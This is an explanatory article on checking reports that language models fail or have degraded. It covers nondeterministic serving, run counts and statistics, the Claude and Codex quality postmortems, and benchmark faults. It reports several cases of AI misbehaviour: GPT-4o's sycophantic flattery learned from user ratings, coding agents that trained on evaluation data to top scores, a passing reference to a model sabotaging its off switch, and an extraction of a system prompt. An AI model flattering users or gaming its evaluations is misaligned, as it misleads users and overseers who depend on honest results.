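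A few months earlier, Yuan and colleagues had tested a wider range of conditions, running four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. On one set of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of a small reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. On 30 problems from a harder competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems. Models that did not write out long reasoning varied much less, presumably because they had fewer chances to reach a near-tie. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. LayerCast kept the share of differing answers below 3.4 percent.

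### Deterministic serving in 2026

By 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both had deterministic modes based on fixing the order of addition. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the speed fell to about 415 because the whole batch had to use slower routines. They suggest that this slowdown and the engineering work may explain why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification, which are the purposes that matter for checking a reported failure.

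Newer systems make answers repeatable with less slowdown. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, periodically recomputes the latest tokens in a standard way, and goes back if they differ. More than half of requests never needed correction. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues report 15 to 324 percent more throughput than with batch-independent routines. They don't guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip or with different software.

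The existing deterministic modes also fail on some models and configurations. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if the same prompt and random seed always give exactly the same scores and tokens on a fixed model and setup. Qin and colleagues varied the batch size, cut prompts into pieces of different sizes, and reused stored results from earlier requests, as busy servers do. With a Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison, and SGLang's did so in one of its two configurations. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind. For example, vLLM in one configuration matched 193 of 296 pairs when only the batches differed. These mismatches were in the scores, and many would not have changed a word of the answer. Qin and colleagues also built their own system, called Vosti, and proved it deterministic under some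 assumptions about the underlying software. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

This definition covers random sampling as well as temperature zero. A company could therefore replay even a one-in-a-thousand answer if it had stored the seed (the starting state of the random draw) with each conversation and kept the same model and setup. An outside investigator of a hosted chatbot depends on the company having kept all of these.

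Getting the same answers on different chips is harder. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made the largest part of the calculation identical on three types of Nvidia processor, though other parts of the model could in principle still differ. They also found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date into the prompt, so tests that ran past midnight had compared different inputs. This alone caused up to 37.6 percent of answers to differ between chips when they would otherwise have matched. It is therefore worth checking that the inputs match, including the parts users never see, before blaming the hardware.

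### How many runs does it take to see a failure?

The failure rate is the share of runs, under fixed conditions, in which the failure occurs. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that the failure occurs in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose "New York City", which appeared in 0.8 percent of runs in the Feynman experiment, had been the dangerous answer. An investigator who tried the prompt 100 times would have about a 45 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need 373 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

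| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 99 |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The 3 percent row corresponds to the salt example. Even if the report were accurate, ten attempts would most likely all produce safe answers, and most people make fewer than ten attempts before deciding that a complaint is wrong.

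The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when an investigator sees no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So with 95 percent confidence, the rate is below about 1 percent after 300 clean runs and below about 6 percent after 50. If a bug originally appeared in 2 percent of runs, 50 clean runs are therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed it.

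When failures do appear, Miller recommends reporting the standard error of the estimated rate. For a yes-or-no outcome this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of runs. For eight failures in 1,000 runs, it is about 0.28 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.2 to 1.4 percent. This approximation is poor with so few failures, and a better method gives 0.4 to 1.6 percent. Both intervals are wide enough that the failure could affect one user in 70 or one in 200.

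### Comparing two versions

Detecting a change in the rate takes many more runs than detecting the failure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has reduced a failure rate from 3 percent to 2 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of runs for each version is then about

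*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Telling a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent takes about 3,800 runs per version. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so telling 20 percent from 30 percent takes only about 290.

3,800 runs may be affordable for a chatbot's short answers, but the cost rises quickly for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 repetitions of the whole benchmark,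 or 18,000 agent runs for each version.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six combinations of agent and model, 52 times each. The typical spread between repeated runs of one combination was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. If they had compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Most comparisons use far fewer. The study covered only one task, and others may be less noisy, but it is a reason to be wary of complaints that an agent has got worse when they rest on a few bad runs.

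### Runs that are not independent

All of these numbers assume independent runs. If the runs are correlated, each additional one adds less information.

Reading tests provide a simple example. They often have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On one such test, called DROP, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for this. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. (*evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, attributes the factor of three to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller measured it on different questions about shared passages.)

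Repeated answers raise a similar problem. Suppose an investigator sends 100 differently worded questions about salt to a chatbot, ten times each. If the model gives bad advice for a few of the wordings nearly every time and never for the others, the 1,000 answers contain little more information than 100 would. Miller splits the variance of an average score over *n* questions into two parts:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

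Here *V* measures how much the model's true success rate differs between questions, *W* is the average variation between answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of answers to each question. More answers per question reduce only the part of the variance that comes from *W*. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one answer to two cuts the variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Collecting more questions is therefore a better way to learn how often users in general get bad advice about salt. Repeating one prompt is the right way to find out whether that prompt fails.

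In coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, a model failed some tasks much more consistently than others. DeepSWE-preview, paired with one agent program, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have solved only about 0.5 percent of them on all five attempts, but it solved 15.5 percent. It would also have solved 88 percent at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9 percent. Many of its failures were therefore close to certain and should be easy to reproduce. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents using office software, reports both variable and consistent results on an expense-claim task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. Three runs are too few to be sure that Doubao always fails this task, but they suggest that anyone investigating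 the failure should look for a consistent cause.

Correlation between runs is especially easy to overlook at temperature zero, where the variation comes mostly from the server rather than from random sampling. Someone who sends a prompt 373 times to an idle server may be repeating the same calculation in a batch of one. If that calculation gives a correct answer, all 373 runs will succeed, and the formula would suggest that a failure rate as high as 0.8 percent is unlikely, even if the failure is common when the server is busy. Spreading the runs over different times of day would help, as would varying the batch size if the investigator controls the server.

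### One striking output

People who report failures rarely post typical outputs. If someone tries a prompt a thousand times and posts the most alarming answer, the screenshot shows that the failure is possible but gives little information about how often it happens. It would look the same whether the failure occurs in 0.1 percent of runs or 10 percent. At the lower rate, the failure has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts, and at the higher rate it is practically certain to appear.

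A failure report is far more useful when it states the number of attempts. One failure in exactly 1,000 independent runs is consistent with rates from about 0.003 to 0.6 percent, a wide range, but one that excludes common failures. This is why it mattered that the software at DEF CON recorded every prompt. Failures can also be selected without anyone intending it. If a thousand people each ask a question once and only the person with the bizarre answer posts it, readers see only that screenshot, and nobody knows how many people asked.

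People who keep only the most extreme results can also mistake what kind of result they have found. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on examples meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, the best of which scored 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules.

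### Right once and right every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try, which hides rare failures on easy questions. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people would find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

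The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of questions, their scores averaged 86 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

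Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The 86 percent is also probably lower than these models would score on easy questions chosen at random, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, a company that wants to run an automated routine task thousands of times a day needs to know the consistent score, because the single-try score would make it overconfident.

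The leading models failed mostly on tasks they could sometimes do, since all five got at least one correct answer in every family. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors across the exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with text. If a user posts one of these mistakes, others may well reply that the same model answered correctly for them.

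## How were complaints that a chatbot had got worse checked?

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse, while others using the same model noticed nothing wrong. Such a complaint is harder to check than a single bad answer because the user is claiming that the failure rate has risen, usually without having measured the earlier rate. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a less worrying explanation: people get used to a model that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws.

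Anthropic admitted that a faulty upgrade to its servers had degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, and more admissions followed over the next three weeks. Just after the first admission, Willison (2025), a software developer, observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints that a chatbot has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Researchers had disputed a well-known 2023 claim that ChatGPT had deteriorated.

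### Claude, August and September 2025

On September 17, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

The first was a routing error that, from August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

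The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. This would have misled anyone who tried to check a complaint. A user who asked again in that conversation would probably get another poor answer and conclude that the failure was consistent, while a colleague who tried the same prompt would probably get a good answer and conclude that the user was imagining things.

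The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. These failures were easy to recognise. The third bug affected how the software chose each token and was the hardest to diagnose.

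| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, later on some platforms |
| Out-of-place characters | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 |
| | Opus 3 (probable) | Late August to September 12 |
| | Sonnet 4 (possible) | Unconfirmed |

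### How the likeliest token went missing

Claude's software discards very unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps those at the top, which together typically account for 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability. The model runs across tens of chips, which have to combine their results to produce the ranking.

In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in the BF16 format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to the more precise FP32 to save time. Because the two formats round differently, two steps that should have picked the same top token could pick different ones, which caused the error. The engineers added a workaround.

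In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that removed the mismatch, and they took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token.

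In the table salt example, the model gave the dangerous answer only a 3 percent chance, but losing the safe token would make that answer almost certain.

The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that triggered the error on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which showed that the fault was in the compiled code. They confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5, and they undid the change on Opus 3 after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same pattern. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, so nobody knows whether it ever affected that model's answers, but they undid the change there too as a precaution.

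### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problem

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These checks did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task.

The early failure rate was also too low for most benchmarks to detect. Suppose Claude normally scored 80 percent on a test and got every misrouted question wrong. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, its score would fall to about 79.4 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two versions, reliably detecting this drop would take around 62,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. A test could also find the error only if it sent its questions through the same routing system as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run its quality tests continuously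 on the live systems.

Privacy rules were another obstacle. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Its engineers could therefore be barred from opening a log that existed, unlike the doctors in the bromide case, who had no log to read. These restrictions protect people who confide in a chatbot, and dropping them to make debugging easier would do more harm than good. But they mean that engineers may depend on users to share the prompt that failed.

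The reports were also confusing because three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not connect them with that day's change to the servers. The company's public log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the diagnosis developed gradually. On September 9, Anthropic listed two bugs and said both were resolved. Three days later, it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

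### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code began complaining again. Claude Code is a program that sends the user's request to the model along with instructions and earlier parts of the conversation, and carries out the model's commands. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes in this program. Customers who sent requests directly to the model through its programming interface were unaffected.

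In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its tests had found that the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort. Anthropic notified users in Claude Code and let them reverse the change, but most kept the default. Users who said that the tool felt less intelligent were therefore describing an effect that the company had already measured. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

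The second change, on March 26, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next message cheaper to process, but a conversation drops out after a period of inactivity. To reduce the cost of reloading everything, the engineers intended the program to delete the old reasoning once if a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest piece. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current task.

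Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also kept changing the text that the cache was supposed to match, so the servers had to process more of it from scratch. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users who were reaching their usage limits unusually fast.

On April 16, Anthropic made the third change, adding an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

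### How the deletion bug stayed hidden from staff

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

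The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open at the time and probably spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. If many customers work this way, a test that always starts a fresh session doesn't reflect ordinary use well.

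Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code from other parts of the system, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

### What the users' own evidence showed

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

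Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News as bcherny. He pointed out that a recent update had stopped saving the reasoning in users' local files, so its absence there did not show that the model had stopped reasoning. This is a fair objection to part of the analysis, but the finding about edits did not depend on seeing the reasoning. He attributed the rest mainly to the new effort setting and a February change that let the model decide how long to think.

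Other users answered that they had always kept the effort on high. One of them sent identifiers for five conversations, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected the February change and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported more bad answers, while someone else said that turning it off had made a huge difference.

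This exchange raises some doubt that the postmortem lists every cause. The user noticed the first serious error on March 20, six days before the deletion bug appeared, and was not using medium effort. None of the three published causes fits that error. It could have been bad luck, since models invented facts before March too, but the postmortem does not discuss letting the model decide how long to think.

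### Criticism of the response

Many users were angrier about how Anthropic handled the complaints than about the bugs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit". As late as mid-April, Anthropic responded to Axios's questions about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post on how to change the effort setting. By the time Axios published its article on April 16, Anthropic had already fixed the deletion bug, which had been in the program for about two weeks.

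Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Nolan that he was glad Anthropic was trying to fix the problems but that "a month to get this out is crummy". Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, made a similar point to LeadDev, noting that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic denies having been less than open and says it began investigating in early March, when it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

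Some critics suspected that Anthropic really made the changes because it was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its servers, but it says it never deliberately degrades its models. This cannot be settled from the postmortem, because lower effort and shorter histories save computing power whatever Anthropic's reason for introducing them.

Some of the evidence against Claude Code was also weaker than it looked. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, almost the same as the 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. InfoQ describes a user who said that the word limits were still in Claude's instructions after Anthropic announced their removal. He wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, and InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the limits had done harm. But the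 script targeted five problems at once, so the improvement cannot show which of them mattered.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI confirmed a failure much faster after it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from users' feedback and internal data that the model was sycophantic, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. They flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

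The sycophancy was frequent enough for users to notice without special tests, and it clearly counted as a failure because OpenAI's published specification explicitly discouraged it. How the update passed OpenAI's checks is harder to explain.

OpenAI said in a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the statement relatively thin. In a fuller account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the automated tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.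 It trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI attributed the problem to changes in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI described all this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

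The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this failure because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on them. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than user approval.

Outsiders had little evidence to work from. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. The earlier version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". This may have contributed to the problem, but the two versions would have differed whatever the original cause, because OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on Sunday night as an emergency measure. Only OpenAI could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the training, by running the old instructions with the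 new weights and the new instructions with the old weights.

### What specific examples contributed

In both Claude cases the complaints were true, although the model's weights had not changed. The faults were in the servers, the settings and the surrounding software, whereas the GPT-4o update had changed the model itself. A user cannot tell from a bad answer which kind of change caused it. People who accused Anthropic of secretly swapping in a weaker model were wrong about the cause, but the unchanged model was not a valid reason to dismiss their complaints.

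In 2025 Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it find the causes, and in 2026 it said that people who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" had allowed it to find and fix the problems. The companies wrote all of these accounts themselves, and no outsider has been able to check the server logs behind them. The companies had an interest in seeming candid and in describing the faults as accidents, but they admitted to some embarrassing mistakes, and their technical explanations fit most of what users reported.

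A good example from a user can also reveal a problem that a company's own search has missed. In October 2025 the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spent a week investigating complaints that it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers and built a feedback tool that could trace a conversation to the exact hardware it had run on. They found several small causes rather than a single large one. These included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

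The investigators missed at least one bug. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user named Fitch describes how Codex had been deleting settings that tell programs where to find fast mathematical libraries, which made some calculations take 11 times as long. Codex deleted the settings before any logging began, so the investigators had no record of it. On January 8, 2026, Fitch sent OpenAI timings, the change responsible, and a short command that anyone could run inside and outside Codex to see the difference. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The bug was easier to demonstrate than a decline in quality because it slowed Codex's tools rather than making the model's answers worse.

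To show that a chatbot has got worse, outsiders need a record from before the decline. One group had been running 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code when a decline appeared in January 2026. Thariq, an engineer at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had introduced a bug on January 26 and removed it two days later. But one of the creators of SWE-bench, a standard coding test, warned in the same discussion that 50 tasks once a day were too few. With that many tasks, the score can have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points from chance alone. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cut the error to less than 1.5 points. That would mean paying for at least 1,500 agent runs every day.

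## How do researchers tell a failing model from a faulty test?

The daily score on those 50 coding tasks could also fall because of a fault in the tasks or in the program that marks them. A test artefact is an apparent failure caused by the question, the scoring or the test environment. Extra runs do not remove it, because if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong every time.

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model solves a problem even once, and not through luck or a leaked answer, it can solve that problem. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem under those conditions, including the wording, the output limit and the method of marking. Anyone who claims that a model cannot do something therefore has to rule out faults in the test, while a critic can refute the claim with one success under fair conditions.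 For unwanted behaviour, the person reporting the failure has the easier task, because one genuine recording of a model sabotaging its off switch shows that it can do so, while no number of runs without sabotage shows that it never will.

### Bad questions and bad marking

The simplest fault in a test is a wrong answer key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for faulty questions in nine widely used tests. For one medical question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, but it rises. In several keys in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a value that should have fallen by a fixed percentage each year fell by a fixed amount instead. Someone who knows the subject can check a key by answering the question without seeing the key.

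Other questions are impossible to answer. Some medical questions refer to a photograph that the model never receives. In a Thai language exam, one passage contains seven nouns, but the scanning software misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the correct option was missing from the list. Researchers can check for such faults by trying to solve the question using only what the model receives. For a puzzle, a conventional program can search for a solution or show that none exists.

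Scoring programs can also mark correct answers wrong. One GSM8K problem asks for the cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", even though the question writes prices with two decimal places. It also took the last number in a response as the answer, which was sometimes a number the model had repeated from the question. Researchers can usually find such errors quickly by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

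Instructions can be ambiguous too. In one safety test for negative stereotypes, models were asked in heavy slang to write a character who was a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" and a schemer. "Bird" is slang for a woman, and models that missed this and wrote about actual birds scored better. Researchers can check for ambiguity by rewriting the instruction so that it has only one reasonable meaning and running the test again.

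### How common are faulty questions?

An earlier audit that Truong and colleagues cite found that about 5 percent of GSM8K's questions were invalid. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about their paper, gives the figure as 5 percent of benchmarks, which the paper does not claim. Even 5 percent of questions can greatly affect a ranking. When the auditors revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. The best models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so faulty questions probably account for much of the difference between their scores.

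The share of faulty questions is higher if it includes marking errors. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid as one public leaderboard scored them. Their percentages imply that 28 of these had marking errors, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key, so checking only the questions and the key would have missed nearly all of them.

Nobody wants to read 14,000 questions by hand, so Truong and colleagues used the pattern of models' answers to decide which to read first. They start from the usual assumption that a model's average score sums up its ability. Under that assumption, the chance that a model with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *z* is

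*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *z*)))

For every question, the chance of a correct answer rises with a model's ability. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to do better on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be faulty. For example, the strong models may write "$7.00" and be marked wrong because of the format.

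For each of the nine tests, the researchers ranked the questions by their average correlation with the rest, and experts read the 50 most suspicious. On the test with the highest rate, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) had real faults. These rates cover only flagged questions, so they don't measure what share of all faulty questions the method caught. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 faults that the earlier audit had missed.

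The method has limits. A sound question may correlate negatively with the others because it tests a different skill, and a question that every model fails has no correlation with the others. The method also needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

### Answers that ran out of room

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may write. If the model reaches the limit before giving its answer, the scoring program finds no answer and records an error. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, measured how often this happens in 2,550 outputs from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the Qwen models' 450 responses to mathematics problems stopped before reaching a final answer, compared with 5 of the DeepSeek models' 300. None of the 750 responses to multiple-choice science questions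 did, so the effect of a limit can depend on the test.

Some of these answers might still have been wrong with a higher token limit. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five of the affected answers reached a conclusion, but only three were right. They did not repeat Qwen's mathematics problems with the higher limit, so nobody knows how many of the 49 would have been right.

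Marking made an even larger difference. The automatic scorer put DeepSeek 7.89 percentage points behind Qwen on the mathematics problems. Yang and Hou then had three AI judges recheck answers that the scorer might have wrongly rejected. When they counted these answers as correct only if all three judges agreed, DeepSeek was 6.89 points ahead. This does not show that DeepSeek was better, because the judges saw 70 of the 75 DeepSeek answers that the scorer had not accepted but only 24 of Qwen's 77, which gave DeepSeek many more chances to gain marks.

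To catch these problems, Yang and Hou recommend recording why each output ended, how long it was, whether it contained a final answer, and whether the scorer could read that answer. A report should also state which answers researchers rescored and how. Most of this information is available while the test runs and takes almost no effort to keep.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim that ChatGPT had deteriorated came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind it. The original headline result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, was that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. The share of its programs that ran without changes also fell, from 52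 to 10 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always printed "prime" would have scored 100 percent. They tried 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves) and found that the March version nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. They argued that the model's default answer had changed while its ability stayed the same. The March version's response for 19,997 supports this, because it listed the divisors it needed to test and then, without doing any division, declared that none of them worked.

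They had a similar objection to the programming test. The June version put formatting marks for display around its code, and these marks stopped the file from running. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper that October, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. On the larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, which is close to chance. The June version classified 98.7 percent of all the numbers as composite. The paper prints 99.7, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7. Removing the formatting marks reversed the result on the programming problems, with the March version solving 26 of 50 and the June version solving 35.

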